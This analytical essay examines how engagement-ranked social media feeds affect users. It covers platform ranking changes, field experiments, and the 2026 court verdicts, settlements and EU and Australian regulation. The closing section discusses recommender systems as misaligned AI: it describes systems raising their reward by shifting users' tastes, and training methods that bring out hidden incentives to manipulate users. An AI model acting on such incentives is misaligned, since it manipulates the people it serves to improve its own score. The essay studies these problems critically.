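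An audit can show what adolescents were exposed to, but not whether it harmed them. In 2022, a British coroner did link exposure to harm in one case, concluding that online material had contributed "in a more than minimal way" to the death of Molly Russell, who died in 2017 at the age of 14. He also found that algorithms had selected some of the material without her requesting it. An inquest has no comparison group, so it can't show how often this happens, but the case is a reason not to be reassured by small average effects.

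Ranking might also harm teenagers indirectly, by keeping them on the apps for longer. Facebook and Instagram users spent much less time on the platforms when researchers gave them chronological feeds, and the trials that cut use found some benefit. However, the evidence that ranking increases use, and that heavier use does harm, comes mostly from adults. In the TikTok experiment, problematic use fell without a measurable improvement in mental health.

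For now, adolescent mental health adds little to the case that engagement ranking caused harm by drift. Haidt also describes a kind of drift, rather like that of the Skolts' snowmobiles, in which families bought phones for narrow reasons and childhood changed around them. But his account is about phones and social media, and most of it could be true even if every feed had stayed chronological. Testing the effect of ranking would take a long trial in which some teenagers kept their usual feed, others got a chronological one, and both groups could use the apps as much as they liked. Meta has already helped run this kind of experiment on adults, with political attitudes as the outcome.

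## What happened when platforms changed their own ranking

From 2019, YouTube and Facebook changed their feeds to undo particular harms, without waiting for trials like that. Their changes provide some evidence on whether anyone can correct a ranking that billions of people already use. Most seem to have helped, at least for a while. But the companies' own figures tend to overstate the benefits, and Facebook later withdrew some of its largest changes.

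### YouTube's demotion of borderline videos

In January 2019 YouTube announced that it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, which come close to breaking its rules. Its examples were videos promoting phony miracle cures, claiming that the earth is flat or telling blatant falsehoods about events such as 9/11. The videos stayed on the site, and people could still reach them through searches, links and subscriptions.

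Outside evaluators rate a sample of YouTube videos against public guidelines to identify borderline ones. Each video gets up to nine opinions, and doctors help judge medical claims. A model learns to predict the ratings, and the recommender demotes any video the model classifies as borderline. YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* reported in December 2019 that, after more than 30 changes, Americans were spending 70% less time watching borderline videos recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to.

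The South China Morning Post noted that YouTube did not say how much time people still spent on borderline videos, and that many of their viewers subscribe to channels that regularly post them. If recommendations of unfamiliar channels had accounted for 40% of borderline viewing (an invented number), a 70% drop in viewing from those recommendations would have cut the total by only 28%.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020), in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*, independently checked the effect of the change. Every day for 15 months, they collected the recommendations that followed the latest videos on more than 1,000 news and information channels, and used a text classifier to estimate how many were conspiracy videos. The share peaked at almost 10% in late 2018 and briefly fell to 3% by June 2019. The researchers also calculated a weighted share that counted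 recommendations beside popular videos more heavily. This share rebounded after May 2019, and by early 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

The two figures are compatible because YouTube measured time watched, while Faddoul and colleagues measured what it recommended to a visitor with no viewing history. Some of the fall might have happened anyway, because the announcement came just after a peak. Faddoul and colleagues rarely found recommendations for videos about the three topics YouTube had named, but other conspiracy theories still came up regularly. They suspected that YouTube monitored the well-publicized topics more closely.

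The demotion also tests the demand account, which predicts that people who lose recommendations will find the same videos by other routes. *YouTube Recommendations and Effects on Sharing Across Online Social Platforms* (Buntain, Bonneau and colleagues, 2020) tracked links to YouTube on Twitter and Reddit for eight months around the announcement. It cites another study in which the share of recommendations going to a set of politically extreme channels fell from 7.8% to 0.4% within weeks. Sharing of these channels' videos and of known conspiracy videos declined steadily on both Twitter and Reddit, while sharing of mainstream news grew. If the demand account were right, links to the demoted videos should have held steady or increased.

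This is evidence against the strongest version of the demand account. But Buntain and colleagues measured sharing, not viewing, and YouTube never published a list of the videos it had demoted.

It is hard to tell how well the demotion has lasted. In a 2021 post for YouTube, Goodrow wrote that viewing of borderline videos from recommendations was "significantly below 1%" and that the goal was to get it below 0.5% of all views. These figures are weak evidence of a lasting effect, because the company had already said in 2019 that borderline videos from all sources made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched.

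*An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube* (2022) found that the recommender still suggested more misinformation to users who watched it. After bots watched videos promoting 9/11 conspiracy theories, the share of recommended videos that promoted them rose from 14% to 43%. It fell back after the bots watched videos debunking the theories. For false claims about vaccines, the share rose from 2% to 13%.

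### Facebook's cuts to anger and reshares

Facebook made its clearest correction by changing one number. The table gives the points it awarded for each reaction, where a like is worth 1. The figures come from *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (Merrill and Oremus, 2021), which used the documents Haugen leaked.

| Date | "Angry" | "Love" and "sad" |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
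| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

Facebook's data scientists found in 2019 that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts and low-quality news. When Facebook cut the weight of angry reactions in its ranking to zero, users saw less misinformation, disturbing content and graphic violence. According to one internal document, their activity on Facebook did not change. A spokeswoman said in October 2021 that the weight was still zero.

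It makes sense that the cut had little effect on engagement. According to a 2020 document, users clicked "angry" 429 million times a week and "like" 63 billion times. Even at five points each, the angry clicks were worth about 3% as much as the likes. They were also concentrated on the worst posts, so removing them from the ranking barely affected most of the feed.

Facebook nevertheless took more than a year to act on its researchers' advice. A proposal to cut the weight began circulating in July 2019, and one employee called it an easy fix, much simpler than detecting toxic comments. Facebook dropped a worldwide version at the last minute because it did not want to treat some emotions as better than others. The worry had some basis, since another employee had pointed out that posts that make people angry may be essential to protest movements against corrupt regimes. But counting anger as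 five likes, or four, was not neutral either. The delay is hard to describe as drift, because Facebook knew about the problem and could have fixed it by changing a number.

Removing the "downstream" boost for civic and health posts is harder to judge, because Hagey and Horwitz don't report, in their account of the documents, how much this reduced the spread of false posts. Other companies seem to have made the same choice for such topics. In *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement* (Hendrix, 2024), Jonathan Stray, who led the experiment with alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, said that two more platforms had described similar changes at a private workshop.

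### Emergency measures and the retreat from politics

Facebook moved much faster in an emergency. Days after the November 2020 election, as false claims of voter fraud spread, the company gave more weight to its own scores for the quality of news publishers, which normally played a minor part in the ranking. The New York Times reported that some employees asked to keep the change, but an executive said it had always been temporary. The 24% fall in exposure to untrustworthy news around that time was calculated by comparing exposure before and after, without a comparison group.

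Weeks later, after the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021, Facebook reinstated emergency protections that it had undone. It also capped the weight on live video at 60 times that of a like, when it had previously gone as high as 600 times. Merrill and Oremus explain that Facebook often set very high weights on new features to get people to use them, and one internal document linked the high weight on live video to the "ultra-rapid virality" of several low-quality videos.

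In February 2021, Facebook began showing less political content of all kinds to small groups of users in a few countries, because people had said they wanted less. It later expanded the policy. The Wall Street Journal reported in January 2023 that politics had fallen from about 6% of what people saw to less than 3%. But a strict version of the policy hurt publishers that Facebook considered high-quality more than outlets that users trusted less, and complaints about misinformation rose. Filtering by topic doesn't distinguish careful reports from false ones, so topic is another imperfect proxy. Meta began to reverse the policy in January 2025.

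### Ranking by surveys and quality ratings

Companies that want to rely less on engagement usually rank by other signals, such as survey answers and quality ratings. YouTube, for example, asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent watching as "valued" only if they give it four or five. Few people answer, so a model trained on the responses predicts how everyone else would have answered. This uses the same technology as predicting clicks, but it predicts what the viewer thought of the video afterward. Arab News reported that the aim was to avoid leaving people feeling bad after hours of uninspired videos.

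Surveys can narrow the gap between what people watch and what they value, but they don't help when people value something false. As Goodrow pointed out, a viewer may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the earth is flat. This is why YouTube also uses evaluators' ratings, which can override both surveys and watch time.

Companies could also let users correct their own feeds, but most people don't use the controls. Stray put the share who do at 1% or 2%. *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos* (2023) surveyed 300 American YouTube users and found that 44% did not know the "Not interested" button existed. Those who knew about it rated it only modestly effective. Stray thinks a small X on every post works better, because people use it more often and their clicks predict fairly well what they would say in a survey.

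Stray and Ravi Iyer, who had worked on these problems at Meta, told Hendrix that ranking by engagement keeps people coming back, and that people often get something out of a service they return to for years. But they said quality signals can keep people for longer. In a 2019 experiment, Facebook removed all its quality signals for some users, who then used the site less. According to Iyer, the signals reduced engagement at first and took about two years to increase it. A manager judged on quarterly engagement would have good reason to reject them.

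YouTube saw a benefit sooner. According to Goodrow, when it demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time over two and a half months was 0.5% higher than it would have been without the change. These results come from companies and from people who favor quality signals, so they may overrepresent favorable outcomes.

The New York Times reported in 2020 that Facebook had trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world". Demoting those posts reduced objectionable content, but people also opened Facebook less often. The company adopted a weaker version that reduced objectionable content less but did not reduce visits.

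A field experiment suggests that this loss was to be expected. In *Toxic content and user engagement on social media* (2022), Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. People spent less time on the sites and saw fewer ads, and their own posts became less toxic. A company that hides toxic posts may therefore lose money, at least for the first six weeks. The experiment was too short to test for the kind of gain that took Facebook two years to appear, and it only removed posts without promoting better ones.

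### Five other ways to rank a feed

Stray and colleagues tested five rankings meant to improve the feed, using a browser extension that intercepted posts on Facebook, Reddit and X, sent the text to the researchers' server and displayed the posts in a new order. Everyone, including the control group, had the same short delay, so slow loading can't explain the results. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, but technical problems delayed three of the rankings until October.

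Several of the rankings were forms of bridging-based ranking, which X already uses to choose which user-written corrections, called Community Notes, to show under a post. In the purest version, Diverse Approval, a language model estimated how valuable a political post would be to an average Democrat and to an average Republican, each on a scale from 1 to 5. The post's score was the lower of the two numbers. A post rated 5 for Democrats and 2 for Republicans therefore scored 2 and ranked below one rated 3 for both, even though the first post's average was higher.

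| Ranking | What it did | Change in affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion and curiosity | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same and lowered insults and outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations of each party | Not significant |
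| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to appeal to both parties | Not significant |
| Add News | Added articles from 95 reliable news sources | −0.044 SD |

Averaged over all five, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD, or about two and a half years of its recent rise in the United States. People became warmer toward the other party but slightly cooler toward their own. Empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not change significantly, and neither did knowledge of the news, even among people who got more news.

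The polarization result is not very secure on its own. Stray and colleagues had planned to test ten main outcomes, and with ten independent tests there is about a 40% chance of at least one result this significant by luck. Only 3,739 people answered the final survey, though dropout was similar in every group. The stronger evidence is that all five estimates pointed the same way and that Piccardi and colleagues had found a similar effect on X.

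The rankings had little effect on business, since they changed average daily use by less than half a minute on each site. Stray and colleagues infer from the small rise on X that a platform's existing ranking isn't always best, even for the platform. That is plausible, but the extension couldn't track phone use, so some of the extra time on X may have replaced time on the mobile app. Diverse Approval, however, reduced time on X and had no clear effect on the other two sites.

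Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the slight worsening in users' experiences (0.038 SD), perhaps because they replaced posts that people had valued with posts from unfamiliar accounts. Of the five rankings, the one that lowered toxic posts and raised constructive ones looks like the best compromise, since it reduced polarization without significantly worsening users' experiences. Google's Jigsaw unit, which built the software that scored posts for that ranking, also helped fund the study.

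If a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, the effect might be larger, because politicians and publishers would have a reason to make their posts less hostile. They would also have a reason to try to write posts that the software rates as constructive but that aren't.

### A reminder to go to sleep

The extension changed what people saw, but the platforms' own models still ran underneath it. When a platform changes its own feed, the recommender also learns from how users respond. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a case on one of China's largest short-video apps where this learning seems to have reversed the effect of a change.

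To reduce late-night use, the company had 28 celebrities record short, friendly videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For one week in 2022, the software added a small bonus to these videos' scores between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one such video, so it changed at most one of the roughly 400 videos an average user received in a day.

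Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the group with the bonus, and total use by 2.18%. The company then removed the bonus, but eight weeks later late-night use was still 3.6% higher than in the control group.

Luo and colleagues think the videos gave the recommender information it had been missing. Suppose a user would watch half of all celebrity clips, but the model predicts that she would watch only a tenth. It rarely shows her one, so it gets almost no evidence that its prediction is wrong. The bonus makes it show her a celebrity clip, she watches to the end, and the model learns that she likes them. It then finds her better videos, and she watches for longer.

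The evidence for an effect on late-night use is strong. The analysis treats each day as separate evidence even though the company randomized users, which makes the results look more precise than they are. But the late-night effect is large enough to remain after correcting for this. Users who were never on the app at night showed no effect, and neither did live streams, which the bonus did not cover.

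The explanation is less certain, because Luo and colleagues couldn't look inside the model. They found that recommendations shifted toward categories popular with fans of celebrity videos, and that the shift continued after the campaign. But over the following eight weeks the share of gaming videos rose by 3.9% and the share of celebrity videos by only 0.6%, which is odd if the model had mainly learned that users liked celebrities. Perhaps the reminders also made some people feel closer to the app, though that wouldn't easily explain why live streams gained nothing. The study did not measure sleep or well-being.

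Even so, the case shows how short tests can mislead. A company that counted only how many people saw the reminder would have called the campaign a success. The model was still optimized for its usual goal, so it used viewers' responses to a message about sleep to learn how to hold their attention.

### Why so much of the old ranking survived

Facebook often decided which corrections to launch by their effect on engagement. Zuckerberg refused in April 2020 to accept a material loss of MSI, and the company chose a weaker model for posts that were "bad for the world". When a company decides this way, the corrections it launches are the ones that reduce engagement little, so it can launch many of them and still leave the most profitable harms alone. The cut to the anger weight is a partial exception, because Facebook held it back for other reasons before learning that it did not reduce engagement.

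Audiences, and perhaps creators, also adapted. After YouTube's demotion, links to known conspiracy videos became less common, but links to other videos from channels that specialize in conspiracies became more common on Reddit. Buntain and colleagues suggest that the change may have helped milder conspiracy videos. Platforms are still adjusting their rankings in response to what creators do. MediaPost's *YouTube Alters 'Shorts' Algorithm For Originality* (2026) reported in October that YouTube would start favoring original short videos, after similar changes by Meta and X.

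A new ranking also doesn't undo what users chose under the old one. YouTube's demotion left subscriptions in place, including any that users had added because of earlier recommendations. On X, turning ranking off did not reverse the shift in opinion that turning it on had produced. A company could ask people to review the accounts they follow, but that would interfere with their choices much more openly than changing the ranking weights does.

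Finally, the people in charge changed their minds or were replaced. Within weeks of buying Twitter in October 2022, Elon Musk dismissed most of the team that had studied the harms of its algorithms. Meta kept the same chief executive, but by January 2025 Donald Trump was about to return to the White House and Joel Kaplan, a Republican, had just become Meta's head of global affairs. That month Kaplan announced that the 2021 reduction of political content had been too blunt. Facebook would again rank political posts from accounts people follow much like other posts, using signals such as likes and views. He said Meta would also recommend more political content to people who seemed to want it and give users more control over how much they saw.

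## What courts and regulators have changed

A company can withdraw its own corrections when its managers or its politics change, as Meta did in January 2025. Corrections that a court or regulator imposes are harder to withdraw, and the first large ones came in 2026. These corrections can change access to a feed (who may use it and for how long), its interface (features such as like counts and autoplay) or its ranking objective, but so far they have mostly changed access and interface.

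### The March 2026 verdicts

On March 25, a Los Angeles jury ordered Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, to pay $6 million to KGM, a 20-year-old woman who had started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 11. Meta's share was 70%. According to Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026), the jurors had to decide whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in her mental health problems and whether defective design had directly caused her distress. They did not have to decide whether the apps had created those problems.

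The companies replied that her medical records described abuse at home and that her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor. But a substantial factor doesn't have to be the main one, so the jury could accept both points and still find in her favor. The verdict concerns one person, so it doesn't show how common such harm is. Her lawyers attacked infinite scroll, notifications, autoplay and beauty filters together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ranking either. The lawyers focused on design because Section 230, part of a 1996 federal law, protects websites from liability for what their users post.

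A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its apps. The state had asked for $2 billion, according to Reason (2026). The case was largely about adults who prey on children, so it had even less to do with ranking. In August a judge in the same case ordered Meta to pay another $567 million and add safety measures for young users, according to Global News' *Meta reaches US$18B settlement in youth social media harm lawsuit* (2026).

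The Los Angeles verdict could still be overturned. MediaPost's *Judge Rejects Meta And Google Bid To Overturn 'Addiction' Verdict* (2026) reported in June that a judge had refused to throw it out, but Meta and Google both appealed in July. NewsRadio WFLA's *Meta And YouTube Appeal Social Media Addiction Verdict* (2026) described the case as the first of more than 20 test trials. About 2,000 related lawsuits were pending at the time of the verdict. At $6 million each, they would cost the industry about $12 billion, though many would probably fail or settle for less. The Star's *Meta settles first US case over school costs* (2026) reported that Meta settled the first school district's test case in May, while about 1,200 districts were pursuing similar claims.

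### Meta's settlement with the states

The states' trial in Oakland ended on August 26, when Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories for up to about $17 billion over ten years. Meta denied wrongdoing. The guaranteed part, about $12 billion, is $1.2 billion a year, or 0.6% of Meta's 2025 revenue. Meta's shares closed up 1.1% that day, so investors had probably feared worse. Texas settled separately for more than $1 billion, and Florida and New Mexico did not join the multistate settlement.

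Meta agreed to limit teenagers to two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram and to block both apps from midnight to 6 a.m., unless a parent allows more. It will silence most notifications during school hours, hide like counts by default and ban filters that imitate cosmetic surgery. It also has a year to start distinguishing among children under 13, teenagers and adults with a set level of accuracy.

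Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, which campaigns for children's safety online, called the Meta settlement imperfect but said it included many protections her side had fought for (Jackson, 2026, *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*). The most important change may be that the time limit is on by default, because Meta had expected almost no teenagers to use an optional one.

Critics doubt that the two-hour cap is low enough. Sharma (2026), in *Two Reasons Meta's Settlement with State Attorneys General is a Win*, cites a 2023 Gallup survey in which teenagers averaged 1.2 hours a day on the two apps combined, and concludes that the cap will restrict only the heaviest users. That is probably right, but those users may be the ones who most need a cap. If a fifth of teenagers spent four hours a day on the apps and the rest spent half an hour (invented numbers), the average would also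 be 1.2 hours, and the cap would halve the heaviest users' time.

A better objection is that nobody has shown such a cap improves teenagers' mental health. The trial in Bradford, which also sets a daily limit, should provide some evidence. Enforcement is another worry. According to the Daily Journal, Judge Gonzalez Rogers largely supported the settlement but asked about ways around the parental controls, and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't monitor their accounts.

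An independent auditor will check Meta's compliance for five years. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta must draw up a plan to correct it, but it can otherwise ignore the auditor's recommendations. This is still a large improvement on the years when only Meta could measure the effects of its changes. However, Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a nonprofit that studies social platforms, pointed out that the states apparently have to keep the reports confidential, so parents and outside researchers may never see the results.

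### The clause about rivals

Meta will pay about 30% of the settlement money only if its rivals YouTube and TikTok adopt similar protections, including a one-hour daily limit, a nighttime block and age checks. The two companies must also together pay as much as Meta's conditional share (Ortutay and Chan, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). Bansal and Hendrix also list Snap among the rivals. If the conditions are met, Meta will tighten its own daily limit and lengthen its nighttime block.

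Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that teenagers who face a restriction on one app "simply move to another". There is some evidence for this. When adults left Instagram in the 2020 experiment, they spent all the time they saved on other apps.

Suppose a teenager spends three hours a day on Instagram and three on TikTok. If only Meta sets a two-hour cap and she moves the lost hour to TikTok, she still spends six hours a day on the two apps, four of them on TikTok. If TikTok then adopted the same cap, it would lose two hours of her time, twice what Meta lost. When one company limits use, the others have more to lose by doing the same, so a rule that covers all of them can achieve what none would do alone.

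But competition only partly excuses Meta. It accepted the two-hour cap without waiting for other companies, so it was evidently able to show some restraint on its own. The condition that rivals pay a matching sum does nothing to stop teenagers from switching apps, and mainly ensures that Meta's competitors lose money too.

The clause also gives state officials a financial reason to pursue Meta's competitors. Keller (2026), in *A Close Read of Big TikTok and Meta Settlements Raises Important Questions*, calls it a "bounty" and found no precedent for it. Judge Gonzalez Rogers questioned whether the conditional payments would ever come due.

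TikTok then settled with Alabama in September for $116.2 million, plus another $183.8 million if enough other states settle too. Jones (2026), in *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims*, put the number needed at 40. CNA's *TikTok reaches first state settlement over teen safety claims* (2026) listed a two-hour daily limit for teenagers in Alabama, pauses after 15 minutes of use and stricter age checks. Meta's conditions include a one-hour limit, and Keller considers TikTok's product commitments fairly weak compared with Meta's. The deals create conflicting incentives, because Meta's rewards states for holding TikTok to strict terms, but Alabama gets more money if other states accept terms like its own.

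### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, a 2022 European Union law, lets regulators act without proving that an app harmed a particular person. It sets extra duties for platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. They have to explain the main factors behind their recommendations and offer at least one feed that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict a user's tastes. Every year they also have to assess whether their systems, including their recommenders, create serious risks, for example to minors, public health or elections, and take reasonable steps to reduce those risks. A company can therefore break the law by failing to look for a foreseeable harm, which comes close to a legal remedy for the problem Winner illustrates with city noise.

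The European Commission, which enforces these duties on the largest platforms, issued three preliminary findings about feeds in 2026:

- In February it found that TikTok's infinite scroll could put users into "autopilot mode". According to Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, TikTok could face a fine of up to 6% of ByteDance's worldwide sales. That would be about $11 billion if ByteDance reached the $186 billion it reportedly hoped for in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".
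- In July it found that Meta had not done enough about the risks of infinite scroll and autoplay to users' mental health, as Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026) reported. In August the Commission was still discussing possible changes with Meta.
- In November it turned to TikTok's recommendations themselves. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* objects to a "rabbit hole effect", in which users who interact with videos about sadness, isolation or body image get more and more of them. TikTok rejected these findings as "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' For You feed* (2026).

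The November finding comes closest to addressing the ranking objective, and the audit of TikTok described earlier found the same pattern. But TikTok may be able to comply by filtering a few sensitive topics while still ranking everything else by predicted engagement.

None of the three findings is a final decision. The companies can reply and propose changes. Cecilia Isola, a researcher in Italy, told Stokel-Walker that this process took a year or more in an earlier case. As of mid-November, TikTok had not formally responded to the latest findings.

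Lisa Dittmer, a campaigner at Amnesty International, which has published its own studies of TikTok, blames the law for the delay. In *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (2026), she argues that enforcement depends on the platforms' own risk reports and that regulators have to prove a breach without clear standards. She wants binding design rules that companies must prove they follow.

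### Australia's age limit

Australia chose a much simpler rule. Since December 10, 2025, large social networks have had to take reasonable steps to keep children under 16 from holding accounts. Companies that don't comply risk fines of up to 49.5 million Australian dollars, while children and parents face no penalty. In January 2026 the government announced that platforms had closed or restricted about 4.7 million accounts. This figure is evidence that companies acted, but it doesn't measure whether children benefited, or how many opened new accounts or kept watching without one.

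In one way the ban is a better test of Haidt's theory than most experiments, because a child who leaves under the ban should find that many friends have left too. But its effects are hard to measure because it applied to the whole country at once. Researchers could compare changes among 15-year-olds with changes among 16-year-olds, but the older group may also use the apps less once their younger friends have gone. The country's online safety regulator planned an evaluation lasting at least two years, so the full results are unlikely before the end of 2027.

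As with the deactivation experiments, even if the ban had a clear benefit, we could not tell how much of it was due to ranking. The ban also does not change the feed people get once they turn 16. Many governments, including most in the EU, have moved toward bans for teenagers, and Dittmer similarly objects that they are regulating children instead of companies.

### The free-speech objections

Age limits and time caps both require a company to know how old its users are, so adults have to pass an age check too. Suppose 100 of every 1,000 users are teenagers and the check is right 95% of the time. It would correctly identify 95 teenagers but also classify 45 adults as teenagers, so about a third of the people under teenage restrictions would be adults. Those adults might then have to hand over an identity document to get their full accounts back.

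Kosseff (2026), in *The First Amendment Problems With Meta's $17 Billion Deal*, argues that such checks threaten the right to speak anonymously. More broadly, he accuses officials of "jawboning", or pressuring a company into restricting speech that the Constitution forbids them to restrict themselves. For example, the settlement hides like counts by default, although a federal appeals court had preliminarily blocked a similar rule in a California law. Meta signed voluntarily, but it had warned that losing could cost it up to $1.4 trillion. Keller adds that users, including children, had no real chance to challenge the deal.

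The objection is strong against the age checks and against the settlement's terms on "age inappropriate" content, which could also keep teenagers from useful information about drugs or eating disorders. It is much weaker against silencing notifications at school, since teenagers can still read every post later.

In *Everyone Cheering The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Against Meta* (2026), Techdirt editor Mike Masnick criticizes the legal theory behind the verdicts. He asks readers to imagine an Instagram that keeps its infinite scroll, autoplay and recommendations but shows only videos of paint drying. He argues that nobody would get addicted to it, so the harm must come from the content, and Section 230 protects the company from liability for that content. He worries that lawyers could use the same theory against any small website that sorts its users' posts.

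The example shows that design does no harm without appealing content, but it doesn't rule out that design adds to the harm. In the Danish experiment, small interruptions cut teenagers' social media activity by about a third without removing any videos. Masnick's argument is more convincing for ranking, because a ranker chooses among posts, while infinite scroll works the same way whatever the posts are about.

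### Why the ranking objective has mostly survived

American law gives ranking more protection than anything else in the feed. Kosseff notes that the Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that the First Amendment protects a platform's choices about what its feed contains. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had also barred the Kentucky school district from basing its claims on algorithms that promote addictive engagement. Lawyers therefore have good reason to target something other than ranking, and the measures reflect this.

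| What changes | United States | European Union and Australia |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Time caps, nighttime blocks and age checks for teenagers | Australia's ban on accounts for under-16s |
| Interface | Hidden like counts, silent notifications, a ban on some filters, optional autoplay | Preliminary findings against infinite scroll and autoplay |
| Ranking | An optional chronological feed for teenagers | A required option without profiling, and a preliminary finding against TikTok's recommendations |

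The settlement lets Meta keep personalized recommendations. Teenagers will be able to switch to a chronological feed, and the privacy group EPIC notes that parents can make it the default. But very few people use optional controls, so most teenagers will probably keep the engagement ranking.

The caps might still affect ranking indirectly, because once a teenager has used up her two hours, a more gripping feed can't get Meta any more of her time that day. But Meta has as much reason as before to raise engagement among teenagers below the cap.

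### Were the people affected too late?

The dates fit Winner's claim that people organize only after a technology has become established. Instagram began ranking its feed in 2016, the public learned of Meta's research on teenagers in 2021, 29 states sued in 2023, and the settlement came in 2026. A user who was 13 when the ranking began was 23 by the settlement. KGM started using YouTube around 2012, about when it began optimizing recommendations for watch time. She was an adult before any jury heard her case, too late for damages to change her childhood.

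Winner expected latecomers to get little more than compensation. The states also won changes to the product, although those changes don't alter the ranking objective. Part of the delay came from Meta keeping its research private until Haugen leaked it, as one would expect on the chosen-design account, so the delay is not evidence for the drift account in particular.

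## What the case shows about steering AI systems already in use

Courts and regulators have mostly left the ranking objective alone, but it is the part of a feed that most interests AI safety researchers. Some see feeds as an early case of misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues something other than what people want. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, made the best-known version of this argument in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

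### Russell's argument

Engineers normally give a machine a fixed objective and let it find the best way to achieve it. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, calls this the standard model of AI. He argues that it fails outside the laboratory because people can rarely state their objectives completely and correctly. A more competent machine can do more damage when its objective leaves something out.

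Feeds are Russell's main present-day example. Software that maximizes clicks can find posts that suit a user's tastes, but Russell points out that it can also raise its score by changing those tastes. In an invented example, one user clicks on 10% of the posts about each of five topics, and another clicks on 50% of the posts about one topic and never on the rest. They click equally often on an even mix of the five topics, but the software can get five times as many clicks from the second user as from the first by showing her only the topic she likes. It would therefore get more clicks if it made the first user's tastes more like the second's.

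Russell adds that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable. In a passage quoted in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, he names the resurgence of fascism as one of the consequences. He is more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, where he writes only that the effect "may be contributing to" polarization and extremism.

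Russell's remedy is a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain what they are, and learns about them from human behavior. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to stop people from switching it off. This would not be enough to fix a feed, because feeds already learn from behavior. A ranker that treated all viewing as evidence of what the user wanted would again ignore that some viewing is impulsive. Researchers have extended Russell's approach to people who act against their own interests, but the machine then needs a good model of when they do so.

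A supporter of the chosen-design account could also ask whom the feeds were misaligned with. If a company wanted engagement and got it, the software did what its owner wanted. "Misaligned" fits Facebook's 2018 change better, because the company had not wanted the outrage.

### Why planning ahead changes the incentive

Russell's claim about changing users depends on how far ahead the software looks. Suppose an app shows a user two videos in a row, each about either gardening or a conspiracy theory. She clicks on 50% of gardening videos and 40% of conspiracy videos. But if the first video is about a conspiracy theory, her chance of clicking on another one rises to 70%.

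| First video | Second video | Expected clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Gardening | Gardening | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0 |
| Gardening | Conspiracy | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 |
| Conspiracy | Gardening | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |
| Conspiracy | Conspiracy | 0.4 + 0.7 = 1.1 |

A one-step predictor picks the video most likely to be clicked right now, so it shows gardening twice. A system that maximizes total clicks shows two conspiracy videos, because the first gets 0.1 fewer clicks but changes the user's tastes, and that change alone adds 0.2 clicks on the second.

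A one-step predictor can still change her tastes by accident. If she had started with a 55% chance of clicking on conspiracy videos, it would have shown her one first and her tastes would have shifted in the same way, but that effect would not have influenced its choice of video.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) distinguishes an incentive to influence people from intent, covertness and harm. Informally, a system has such an incentive when influencing people increases the reward it receives in training. The planning system in the example has this incentive even if its designers never thought of changing anyone's tastes.

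### How the incentive can return

Using a one-step predictor may not remove the incentive, though it looks like an easy way to do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive "hidden" if a system behaves as though the incentive did not exist. They tested whether changing the training method could make a system act on a hidden incentive.

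In one test, a program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with its future self. Cooperating lowered its immediate reward by half a point and raised its reward in the next round by a full point. The program learned only from its immediate reward, so it should never have learned to cooperate, and with ordinary training it almost never did.

Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many copies of a program side by side and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Large populations often learned to cooperate, even though each copy still learned only from its immediate reward. One likely reason is that copies that happened to cooperate had built up higher scores by the time the method compared them, so it kept them.

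The researchers also built a toy news site where users grew more interested in whatever topic the recommender put at the top, and came back more or less often depending on how much they liked it. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but users' interests changed faster and further. Among equally accurate recommenders, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. This suggests the problem could get worse as systems improve. The researchers designed the toy users to be easy to change, so the test doesn't show how easily real people change.

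Moving the copies between environments, so that none benefited from its own earlier influence, largely solved the problem in the simple tests but did not work well on the news site.

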